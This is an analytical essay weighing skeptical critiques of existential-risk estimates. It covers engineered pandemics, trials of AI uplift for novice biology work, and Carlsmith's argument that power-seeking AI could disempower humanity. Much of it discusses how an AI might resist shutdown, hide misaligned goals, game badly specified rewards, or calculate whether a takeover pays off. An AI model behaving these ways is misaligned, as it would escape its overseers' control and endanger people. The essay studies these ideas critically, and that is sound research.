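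Laas has a doctorate in gene technology and had advised an EU member state on biological matters for 13 years. He had already written that he couldn't see the risk getting anywhere near 1% unless countries spread dangerous agents and laboratories around in the name of defense. He also argued that an attacker would need a large and sophisticated delivery system. Jeff Kaufman, who works on biosecurity, replied that a contagious disease does most of the spreading itself, so the difficulties of the Soviet program don't apply. But he agreed with Laas that much past biosecurity work had probably made people less safe. Laas is well qualified, but one skeptic doesn't show what "most experts" think.

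JWS, who described himself as generally a big fan of Thorstad's work, objected to how Thorstad had used the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants gave forecasts and revised them after discussion. In part 11, Thorstad reported that the superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, had lowered their median estimate of the biological risk from 0.1% to 0.01%. He didn't mention that the specialists in the same tournament had raised theirs from 0.7% to 1%. Anyone who appeals to expert opinion should report both changes. Grilo noted that about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters, which is one reason to give the specialists' estimate less weight.

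| Source | Outcome and period | Probability | Ord's estimate is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe, next 100 years | 1 in 30 | – |
| 2008 Oxford survey | Extinction by 2100 | 1 in 50 | 1.7 |
| Tournament specialists | Extinction by 2100 | 1 in 100 | 3.3 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, terrorism | Extinction, per century | about 1 in 7,000 | 240 |
| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 1 in 10,000 | 330 |
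| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, warfare | Extinction, per century | about 1 in 20,000 | 670 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, research | Existential catastrophe, per century | 1 in 12,500 to 1 in 625,000 | 400 to 20,000 |

The tournament specialists' estimate of 1% is almost within the factor of three that Ord allowed for error in his 3.3%, and they were forecasting extinction alone. JWS concluded that this difference is too small to count as deep skepticism. Thorstad could answer that the superforecasters disagree with Ord by a factor of over 300, but he would then be relying on good general forecasters rather than subject specialists.

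In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill covers much of the same ground as Ord, including cheaper biotechnology, laboratory escapes and state weapons programs. He reports that the experts he knows typically put the risk of extinction from an engineered pandemic this century at around 1%. In part 14, Thorstad again found too little argument for the number. The typical view among experts MacAskill knows is also weak evidence of what experts in general think, for the same reason that the views of Thorstad's eleven or so people are.

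The skeptics Thorstad quotes mostly discuss what terrorists could do with the tools of their own day, while Ord considers what anyone, including governments, could do over a hundred years, so they could both be right. 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, a guide for people choosing careers, is more open about the uncertainty than the confident statements on either side. It lists expert alarm, historical near misses, worrying technology and numerical estimates as grounds for concern, and calls all of them equivocal.

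### Has AI made an attack more likely?

The last posts in Thorstad's series on biology discuss the claim that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could help people make biological weapons. If true, this would strengthen Ord's argument about access, because the number of people able to make such weapons would grow quickly if amateurs could learn to do an expert's work from a model. Researchers can also partly test this claim, unlike a forecast for 2085.

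The research institute RAND ran one of the first large tests, published in January 2024. Teams playing attackers wrote attack plans, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. Expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Effective altruists didn't ignore the result, since a summary of it is the first post listed on the EA Forum's *Biorisk skepticism* page. At the end of that year, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the available studies, found them immature and often speculative, and concluded that the models of that time posed no immediate risk.

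Laboratory work requires manual skill that written plans leave out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, therefore put 153 people with almost no laboratory experience into a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Each worked alone on tasks that represented the main steps of producing a virus. Half had only the internet, and the rest also had the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

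So few people succeeded in the trial that it can't rule out a benefit from AI. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also warn against treating the result as a worst case, because later models, better tools and more practiced users could all improve on it. AI companies have since released much stronger models.

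Before the trial, specialists and superforecasters predicted that 12% of the people without AI and 27% of those with it would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both figures, and especially how much AI would help. This is only one experiment, and the participants did better than expected on one of the tasks. But informed intuitions about biological risk can rarely be checked, and the error here was in the direction that Thorstad would have predicted.

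Olvera interviewed several people with long laboratory experience for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, and they said that biological weapons are hard to make and that AI may not change this much in the near term. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, told Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, that researchers and companies have been too fixated on novices. If the main danger is that AI makes skilled people more capable, a trial with novices would miss it.

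AI companies have meanwhile become more cautious. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on stricter protections meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes the company as explaining that it could no longer clearly rule the danger out. Anthropic also has a higher threshold, for models that could help with novel weapons.

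Novel weapons are closer to what Ord fears, since Millett and Snyder-Beattie say no existing disease has all the properties needed to cause extinction. But a company that can't rule something out, or that adds protections to be safe, hasn't estimated how likely it is. RAND measured the quality of plans, and Hong and colleagues measured performance on separate laboratory tasks, with materials and equipment provided. Neither study covers whether someone would want to kill everyone, whether the pathogen would reach nearly the whole world, how governments would respond, or whether the survivors could rebuild.

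The trial's main result is also a ratio, which doesn't show how large the underlying risk is. If AI made every attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed and changed nothing else, a risk of 1 in 30 would rise to about 1 in 21, and a risk of 1 in a million would rise to about 1 in 700,000. Ord and Thorstad could both accept the trial's result and still disagree as much as before about the size of the risk.

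## What did Thorstad object to in the report on power-seeking AI?

Thorstad's main objection is that Carlsmith's report shows that power would be useful to an AI system, but not that the system would seek it. AI accounts for most of Ord's total risk estimate, but parts 6 to 8 of Thorstad's series discuss Carlsmith's report instead. Open Philanthropy had asked Thorstad to review the report before he had a blog.

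### The six premises

*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* sorts the dangers of AI into deliberate misuse, structural problems such as arms races, accidents in complex systems, and systems whose goals conflict with their operators' goals. Carlsmith estimated only the risk from conflicting goals, and only for what he calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy, make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and model the world well enough to predict the effects of gaining or losing power over people. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, makes plans but doesn't qualify, because it models nothing beyond the board.

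Many failures of such a system would not harm humanity as a whole. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power to one town but not another, against its designers' wishes. That would count as power-seeking only if the AI also did something like hack other computers for more processing power or resist its operators' attempts to take it off the grid.

The argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070. Each credence assumes that the earlier premises are true.

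| Premise | Carlsmith's credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| High-impact failures: some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
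| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly. If people want tables and the cheapest wood is flammable, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants a fire. In the same way, companies might end up with systems that plan and are strategically aware because those are the cheapest to train.

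Thorstad saw reasons for and against the premise that alignment is difficult. Developers mostly search for systems that score well on some measure, and a system can score well while pursuing something else. If a green arrow marks the exit in every maze an AI trains on, the AI may learn to look for green arrows, and will then walk past the exit in a maze where the arrow is somewhere else. But developers can train hard against any power-seeking they can see, and they have legal and commercial reasons not to release a system they don't trust. He thought humanity would more likely than not keep control even if AI caused a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

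The total is the product of the credences, so it changes in proportion to each one. If alignment difficulty falls from 40% to 20%, the total falls to 2.6%, and if it rises to 80%, the total rises to 10.3%. A reader who treats feasibility and incentives as certain, which is easier to do in 2026 than it was in 2021, gets 9.9% from the other four premises. Using his own low and high values for all the premises, Carlsmith got totals from about 1% to about 40%. He also wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

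In May 2022, a year after he made the report public, he added a note that his estimate was now above 10%. He gave no reason or new credences in the note, so readers can't tell which of them he changed. Small changes would be enough, since the total reaches 10.2% with alignment difficulty at 50%, high-impact failures at 75% and disempowerment at 55%.

### What the reviewers thought

Twelve reviewers let Carlsmith publish their comments, and an economist who also reviewed the report declined. In a questionnaire, reviewers were asked whether the project made sense, what the key argument was, and what seemed unclear or unconvincing. They were also asked to comment on the idea of an APS system and to give rough probabilities. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, dated his answers 10 August. Carlsmith added Eli Lifland's review in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in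 July 2023.

Four of the twelve were academic philosophers: Levinstein, David Wallace, and Tarsney and Thorstad of GPI. Nate Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is well known for its pessimism about AI. Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo later co-wrote *AI 2027*.

| Reviewer | Alignment difficulty | Disempowerment | Total risk by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 95%, on a similar premise | – | over 77% |
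| Kokotajlo | 75% | 95% | 65% |
| Lifland | 75% | 80% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 65% | 50% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 70% | 64% | 9% |
| Carlsmith, for comparison | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 50% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 30% | 75% | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 80% | 90% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 40% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 15% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | – | far below 1% | under 0.001% |
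| Thorstad | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

The median of the twelve totals is about 3%, close to Carlsmith's original estimate, but the highest is over three million times the lowest. The separate credences show why people disagree. The anonymous engineer was more pessimistic than Carlsmith about both alignment and disempowerment, but gave high-impact failures only a 10% chance and so arrived at 2%. Wallace's total is low mainly because he gave feasibility 10%.

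Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, filled in his own numbers for the Alignment Newsletter before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, then thought he should have said about 4%. His agreement is better evidence because he hadn't seen Carlsmith's numbers, though he knew the argument and worked in the same field.

Thorstad's six credences were 75%, 20%, 0.1%, 30%, 0.5% and 98%. They multiply to about 1 in 4.5 million, roughly 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's total. Alignment difficulty accounts for a factor of 400, and disempowerment for another factor of 80. Thorstad was later reluctant to defend any particular figure, so these numbers are best treated as his opinion when he filled in a questionnaire. Tarsney, who worked at the same institute and shares some of his doubts about instrumental convergence, put the total at 3.5%.

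### Useful, but worth pursuing?

In his blog posts, Thorstad separates two claims that are easy to confuse. Goal realization, which he then called "likelihood of goal satisfaction", is the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals. Goal pursuit is the claim that the agent would pursue power. He thinks goal realization is nearly trivial, since even toddlers and toads would achieve more of their goals if they controlled more resources. But this doesn't establish goal pursuit, because an agent that would benefit from power may not be disposed to seek it.

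A nurse could do far more for her family and her patients with a billion dollars. Suppose she values the next ten years of her ordinary life at 100 points, ten years as a billionaire at 300, and ten years of trying and failing to build a huge company at 60. If her chance of success is 1 in 10,000, trying is worth just over 60 points in expectation, so she stays a nurse, and goal pursuit is false of her even though goal realization is true. In 2023, Gallow also used the example of becoming a billionaire to argue that whether an agent should pursue something depends on the downsides and the chance of failure as well as the benefit.

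Carlsmith had written in the report that few people have good reason to devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but that most would cross the road to pick up a check for a billion dollars. The nurse would cross the road for the check with the same goals as before, because success is nearly certain and the attempt takes two minutes. She might still leave it there if it belonged to one of her patients.

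Thorstad argued that Carlsmith mostly defends goal realization, the claim that power would help AI systems achieve their goals. He said the report also needs an argument that systems that know this are likely to seek enough power to disempower everyone, and that he had "literally not seen an argument" for that. He had already asked in his review for a more positive case for instrumental convergence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) extends the objection to other leading defenses of the thesis.

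Some people inside the field, including Garfinkel, had the same doubt. In his answers to *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he called the report much clearer than almost all other writing on the subject, but said instrumental convergence was its least convincing part. He was nervous about how much the argument relied on an AI's "objectives", and thought it plausible that developers could simply select for systems that don't seek power.

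### What Carlsmith had said about motivation

The report does contain a short argument about motivation. An APS system plans toward its objectives and can predict what power would do for them. Carlsmith thinks we should by default expect such a system to seek power if it is pursuing a faulty objective, power would promote that objective in its situation, and it is in a position to recognize this. He treats this as an empirical claim that could have exceptions. For instance, training might produce a grid controller that never considers plans for gaining power. He thinks that would be hard to arrange in a system that otherwise understands its situation, but he lists this part of the argument among those where his concepts are most likely to mislead.

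The report's main experimental evidence is a game of hide-and-seek. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players in a space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for finding them, but didn't reward either team for touching the objects. The hiders learned to block the entrances to their room. The seekers then learned to climb in with a ramp, and the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it away. So agents can learn to control resources without being directly rewarded for it.

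This is evidence for goal pursuit as well as goal realization, because the players took the ramps. But a ramp in this game is like the check across the street, because taking it requires almost no effort and nobody punishes the attempt. Carlsmith acknowledged that the environment was very simple and that the researchers weren't trying to discourage this behavior, whereas the developers of a commercial system presumably would be.

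Carlsmith had also considered costs. He observed that a contractor who wants money for himself is usually safe to hire, because the client pays him for the work, keeps him away from the company's bank account, and can rely on the law if he steals. Similar controls might work on AI systems with faulty objectives, as long as monitoring and security keep up with the systems' abilities. A reader later accused Carlsmith of leaving out this kind of cost-benefit reasoning, but withdrew the charge after Carlsmith quoted the passages.

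The weakness is in how Carlsmith stated instrumental convergence. He distinguishes systems that wouldn't seek power in a faulty way in any physically possible situation from systems that won't do so in the situations they actually meet. His version of the thesis is that a system with faulty objectives will probably fail the first, stricter test. That isn't very alarming, because many people would fail it too. An honest accountant might embezzle under some bizarre combination of temptation and threats, but never face that combination. The alignment premise is about situations that deployed systems will actually meet, so Carlsmith needs a further argument about how hard it would be to control their objectives, abilities and surroundings. He later agreed that he should have been clearer about that step, and that the discussion of instrumental convergence was one of the report's weakest parts.

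### How easy would a takeover have to be?

In 2024 Carlsmith published *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, which replaces the general thesis with a list of conditions. An AI that rationally tries to take over the world has to be able to plan, has to act on its plans, and has to consider takeover among its options. It has to care about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and pay off. Its incentives must also favor the attempt, which depends on:

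- how satisfied it would be with its best peaceful option
- how much it would value the world after a successful takeover
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing
- how likely it is to succeed
- how much it dislikes the outcome if it tries and fails

Carlsmith treats the AI's decision as roughly an expected value calculation. Let S be the value the AI puts on success, minus whatever it dislikes about the means, F the value of a failed attempt, and B the value of its best peaceful option. If the probability of success is p, trying is rational when pS + (1 − p)F > B, or equivalently when p > (B − F)/(S − F). If success is worth 100 to the AI, failure 0 and the peaceful option 50, the AI should try only if its chance of success is above 50%. If the peaceful option is worth 90, the chance must be above 90%. The nurse faced the same kind of decision,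 and this calculation is the step from goal realization to goal pursuit that Thorstad wanted to see.

The calculation also shows how much the older arguments for AI risk assume. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that has to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to keep checking that it has. Such an AI gains almost nothing from the takeover. If the peaceful option is worth 99.99, a takeover is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 99.99%. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* concedes that the classic arguments, by Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, lean heavily on the assumption that AI will be able to take over very easily and in many different ways. The number of ways matters because an AI that is unwilling to lie or kill could look for one that doesn't meet its own definition of lying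 or killing.

If takeover is harder than that, the incentives become much less clear. The only available route might leave the AI ruling a wasteland or sharing power with other AI systems that have different goals. The AI might also have other motives that it could satisfy better by peaceful means. Carlsmith compares this to a person who wants to make one paperclip and also to spend the week with family. A month-long campaign of world conquest would make the paperclip slightly more certain, but the person would lose the week with family.

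This concession is bigger than it might seem, because the 2021 report doesn't rely on a single AI that can take over easily. Carlsmith wrote in it that he put less weight than other authors on sudden leaps in capability and on one actor coming to dominate the world, and much of the report is about many systems used by many companies and governments. In discussing the 2024 essay, he said he didn't think there was a very clean argument for expecting dangerous power-seeking from systems that can't take over easily. He offered a catalogue of challenges instead, which become more worrying as takeover gets easier. He still thought that something close to the classic argument applies to systems that can take over very easily, and he suspected that many skeptics simply doubt that AI will ever be that capable.

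Thorstad was therefore right about the gap, which Carlsmith filled only for extremely powerful systems. For weaker systems, Carlsmith's 40% estimate for alignment difficulty is a judgment about how well developers will cope with a list of problems.

### Do six premises make the risk look too small?

Other critics thought Carlsmith's method pushed his estimate down. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, praised the report as clear and well-reasoned but called its 5% estimate much too low. He expected AI to arrive sooner, and expected governments and companies to handle it so badly that they would fail even if alignment weren't especially hard.

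Soares also objected to multiplying so many credences. People who split a claim into many steps often avoid giving any step a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90% can't get more than 53% from six premises, however strong the evidence. They may also forget to update on the earlier steps. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, that is evidence that the world is bad at stopping them, which should raise the credence in disempowerment. Finally, catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. Kokotajlo's six credences multiply to 44%, but he put the total at 65%.

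Soares thought the estimate should be built from the conditions for survival, since several things have to go right for humanity to survive. To use invented numbers, five conditions at 80% each would leave a 33% chance of survival and a 67% risk. Lifland objected similarly in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thought it more natural to ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and that asking how to avoid one disaster systematically biases Carlsmith and his readers toward low estimates of the risk.

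Carlsmith had anticipated much of this. He called his total a lower bound and thought he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios outside the six premises. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%, but he admitted that this was a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he added that people who leave a claim whole can overlook how many things it requires. That is a good reason to split the argument up, but the method gives different answers depending on whether someone lists the steps to disaster or the steps to safety, and neither list is obviously the right one. When 21 superforecasters later reviewed the report, their survey included an extra question about this bias.

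### Which credences should fall?

The distinction between goal realization and goal pursuit doesn't affect whether people will be able to build APS systems, or whether losing all power to them would be a catastrophe. Thorstad gave both premises slightly higher credences than Carlsmith did. The distinction also has little bearing on whether people will have incentives to build these systems, so Thorstad's 20% credence in that premise needs a separate defense. His review did ask for more clarity about what counts as planning and how much strategic awareness a system needs. Someone who sets those requirements high could reasonably doubt that companies will need such systems.

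The objection matters most for the premise that alignment is difficult. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) separates the claim that some capable systems will have misaligned goals from the claim that some of those systems will seek power. Carlsmith's maze and other training examples support the first claim much better than the second. Suppose, for illustration, that his 40% for the premise came from an 80% chance of misaligned goals and a 50% chance that power-seeking follows. A reader whom Thorstad persuades to cut the 50% to 10% ends up with 8% for the premise and about 1% for the total. To reach Thorstad's 0.1% for the premise, the same reader would have to put the chance of power-seeking at 1 in 800. The lack of an argument for power-seeking can't justify that much confidence, which would require positive evidence that developers can easily prevent it or that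 AI systems will nearly always have better options.

The credences for high-impact failures and disempowerment are harder to assess because they assume that alignment has already proved difficult. The disempowerment premise also assumes that AI systems have sought power and caused a trillion dollars of damage, so a general doubt about whether they would seek power should mostly be gone. Thorstad can still question whether they would seek enough of it, since an AI might want a larger budget without wanting to control the world. But Carlsmith's premise requires only that power-seeking by many systems add up to disempowerment, so no single system has to want total control. Thorstad's 0.5% therefore requires a further reason to think that people would recover, and his review did raise skepticism about permanent disempowerment as a separate objection. Replacing his 0.5% with Carlsmith's 40% would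 raise Thorstad's total from 1 in 4.5 million to about 1 in 57,000.

Like Thorstad, Garfinkel found instrumental convergence unconvincing, but he gave a 15% probability that alignment would be difficult, which is 150 times Thorstad's figure. Replacing Carlsmith's 40% with that 15% and keeping his other estimates gives a risk of 1.9% by 2070.

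## Is there a sound argument that advanced AI would try to disempower humanity?

Nobody has yet produced a sound argument that advanced AI systems would try to disempower humanity whatever their goals. Thorstad reaches this conclusion in his June 2026 paper on instrumental convergence, after examining an informal argument and a mathematical one. He is mostly right about both. But he also argues that we should expect AI systems to behave decently because language models understand morality well, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

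In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) discuss two influential arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe, one of which concerns power-seeking.

### How much power would an AI have to want?

Thorstad had already separated the claim that power would be useful to an AI from the claim that it would pursue power. He now adds that even the second claim, goal pursuit, is too weak to show that an AI would try to disempower humanity. Most people pursue some power, if only by working for wages. Far fewer rob banks, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because people expect to fail, but also because most find the prospect unappealing.

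The argument for existential risk therefore needs what he calls catastrophic goal pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents would probably pursue so much power that succeeding would permanently disempower humanity. An AI that seeks a larger computing budget shows goal pursuit. Catastrophic goal pursuit would require it to seek so much power that humanity would permanently lose control if it succeeded, and to accept that outcome.

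Writers on AI risk often give no argument that advanced AI would try to disempower humanity. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, infers that a misaligned AI will try to do this because it is useful for a large range of misaligned goals. Thorstad answers that agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others to one. He could use more money for many purposes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he were sure of getting away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values (2026)* similarly argues that stories of AI takeover assume an agent with one overriding goal, which evolved minds don't have. This is a fair description of people, but it is less clear that it will be true of machines, and an agent with ten goals could still find power useful for all ten.

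Carlsmith's report considered a different argument from evolution. Some people think humans seek power only because evolution rewarded it, so AI systems, with a different history, won't. He replied that the case for AI risk depends on power being useful, not on AI resembling humans. But he took one version of the objection more seriously, which is that evolution did not select against seeking power, while AI developers can try to build systems that don't seek it, and this may not be so hard.

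Someone can worry that AI will disempower humanity without believing in catastrophic goal pursuit as Thorstad defines it. If only one in twenty highly capable systems wanted total control, it would be false that many do, but the risk could still be enormous if that one had a good chance of getting it. So refuting catastrophic goal pursuit doesn't refute every argument from power-seeking. It does mean the remaining arguments have to be about particular kinds of systems and how people train them.

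### From small flaws to catastrophic ones

The informal argument has two premises. The first is that people will soon deploy many misaligned AI systems, meaning systems with goals that are undesirable from a human point of view. The second is that misaligned systems would probably pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

Thorstad's objection is that no single meaning of "misaligned" makes both premises plausible. A system that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea is misaligned by this definition. If that is enough, the first premise is almost certainly true, but nobody would expect an excessive fondness for green tea to end in the conquest of humanity. The second premise needs something far worse, and Thorstad describes two possibilities:

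- Catastrophic underweighting: the system thinks human disempowerment is much less bad than it should.
- Rapid swamping: the system gives disempowerment some weight, but values another goal so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm. Suppose it counts disempowerment as a loss of a million points and each cured patient as a gain of one. It would accept disempowerment in order to cure two million people.

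Defenders then have to show that developers will build and release systems with flaws this severe. They usually begin with badly specified rewards. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for seeing few dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick, but the robot just stood the red brick on end. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has imagined a far worse case, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives every living person tumors to test its drugs.

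Goals can also generalize badly even when the reward is correct. An agent that learned to open chests with keys learned to pursue the keys themselves, so where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Another learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, then cut down whole forests in new surroundings. Finally, developers may miss such flaws, because advanced systems are hard to interpret and a system with the goal of disempowering people would have a reason to hide that goal.

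Thorstad accepts that all of this happens to some degree, but he denies that anyone has shown it will scale up to something catastrophic, and says that no known example comes close. That is a good objection to inferring catastrophe from these examples. But the examples are a little worse than the word "slight" suggests. The agent with the bucket gave up watering the tomatoes entirely, and the result was harmless only because the agent had so little power. Even a complete failure can do no damage in a toy world, so the harmlessness of past failures is weak evidence about what the same failures would do in a more capable system.

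### Why most goals count against shutdown

According to Thorstad, theorists turned to mathematics because informal arguments like this one had failed to persuade. Turner, Smith and colleagues presented the best-known result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021). They study an agent that moves between a finite number of states. Each state carries a reward, and the agent, which may discount later rewards, always acts to maximize the total.

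In a simplified version of their example, an agent is in a corridor and has three options. It can shut down permanently, enter a small room with two places to settle, or enter a larger room with three. It can't leave a room once it enters. If the agent is very patient, only the place where it ends up matters, and there are six such places, counting shutdown.

There are 720 ways to assign rewards of 1 to 6 to the six places, with a different reward for each. Shutdown is one of the six places, so it has the 6 in 120 of these arrangements, and the agent shuts down only in those. The 6 is in the small room in 240 arrangements and in the larger room in 360.

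This is roughly what Turner and colleagues mean when they write that "most" reward functions favor an option. They take a reward function, list every way of permuting its rewards among the states, and count how many of the resulting versions favor each option. They prove that if one option contains a copy of everything another offers, with the states relabeled, at least as many versions favor the first as the second, whichever reward function they start with. But they count every version equally, however likely anyone is to build an agent with those rewards, and they acknowledge in a footnote that some versions may be likelier than others in practice.

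They define "power" as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure a state's power by taking the best result an agent could get from it under each reward function and averaging over many reward functions, leaving out the reward for the state the agent is already in. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The small room has 2/3, the average of the better of two draws, and the larger room has 3/4. States with more options have more power, and an agent usually has to stay switched on to keep its options open.

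The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost is just to the player's left, turning left leads to one "game over" state, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other states. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, even though the great majority have nothing to do with the game's real score.

It is not true by definition that most reward functions favor gaining power. Turner and colleagues also describe a small environment in which moving toward greater power is best for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions, because it is a detour for the others.

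Their theorem covers only agents that act optimally in finite environments they can fully observe, and they write that it doesn't prove superintelligent AI will seek power. But they conjecture that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, later showed that the agent doesn't have to be optimal. Its way of making decisions only has to be retargetable, meaning that a change in its goal redirects its choices toward other outcomes. Many imperfect procedures meet that condition, so the fact that real AI systems make mistakes is a weak objection.

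### Three gaps between the theorem and a catastrophe

Thorstad calls his first challenge to the theorem premise shifting. Turner and colleagues' proof is about shutdown, but the argument for existential risk needs a claim about disempowering humanity. He thinks shutdown avoidance mainly helps explain why people couldn't simply turn off an AI that was already trying to take over, not why the AI would try to take over.

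The theorem is slightly stronger than this suggests, since it also applies to agents with harmless goals. An AI that only wanted to save whales might resist being switched off, and the conflict with its operators could grow. But someone would have to show that it does grow, since the AI might hide a backup copy and do nothing else. Power in the theorem's sense also just means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, so an agent whose goal is to benefit humanity would want it too.

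The second challenge is about whether the threat would last. Thorstad asks what would happen if designers replaced the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can wander through forever but never leave. If Dreamland has 30 places and the two rooms still have five between them, the best place is in Dreamland in 30 of every 35 arrangements, or 86%. By the same reasoning that made shutdown unattractive, most agents would now choose Dreamland.

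A defender could accept this, but then the danger has an easy solution. Or the defender could answer that a clever agent would see that the 30 places are much the same and value them alike, as a form of shutdown. That seems right, but it means we can't predict what an agent will do from the number of states in a diagram, which the original argument against shutdown was based on. This is Thorstad's best point against the theorem, because it doesn't depend on optimism about AI.

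The third challenge is that facts about permuted goals don't predict behavior. Thorstad imagines that he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. He values the first outcome at 1 and the others at −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign these values to the four outcomes, and 18 of them make a crime the best option. But nobody would conclude that he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal. His upbringing and his ability to learn right from wrong made some assignments far more likely than others, and adding more crimes to the list would not make him more dangerous.

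AI training is also a selective process, though a much less reliable one. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. An earlier version of Thorstad's paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), framed the objection in terms of "designer neutrality". If a theorem assumes nothing about what designers will do, the most we can learn from it is that they should use some judgment.

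### What if training selects the goal?

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of DeepMind had already tried to account for training in the theorem in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They consider only the goals that fit an agent's training, meaning those for which its behavior in training was the best possible. Several goals usually fit. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" fit that training equally well. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end.

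Krakovna and Kramar then suppose that the agent reaches a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. They start with any goal that fits the training and makes shutdown the best choice, and swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for some state that the agent could visit again and again. The new goal fits the training just as well, because neither state came up in training. But the agent would now rather carry on, since it can collect the large reward repeatedly instead of once. If there are nine such states, each goal that leads the agent to shut down has nine counterparts that lead it to carry on, so the agent avoids shutdown under about 90% of these goals. In general the share is n/(n + 1), where n is the number of states that work for the swap.

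This is an improvement because it rules out goals that conflict with what the agent did in training, but it only partly answers Thorstad. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks at random among the goals that fit, and that the agent cannot reach anything it saw in training from the new situation. In effect, training has no influence on how the agent values anything new. That is a reasonable model of an agent trained only on CoinRun, but a poor model of a system trained on millions of pages about the world, including many about people switching off machines. They also assume that no state has a negative reward, so carrying on never reduces the agent's total reward. They list all these assumptions and ask other researchers to relax them.

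The Dreamland problem also remains. If designers replaced shutdown with a large enough network of places to revisit, the same swaps would favor going there.

### Predicting an agent with unknown goals

Gallow and Tarsney both ask what one could predict about an intelligent agent whose goals were completely unknown. They want to find out how much follows from rationality alone, since the classic arguments for AI risk appeal to it. Neither believes that real AI systems will have random goals.

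Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds very little support for the argument that advanced AI would try to disempower humanity. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, with desires drawn at random from all possible desires. For any single decision between two options, she is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. Unlike Turner and colleagues, Gallow lets Sia care about how an outcome comes about as well as the outcome itself. For example, if Sia wants to calculate the digits of pi, she may not want to interrupt the calculation to turn humanity into computers.

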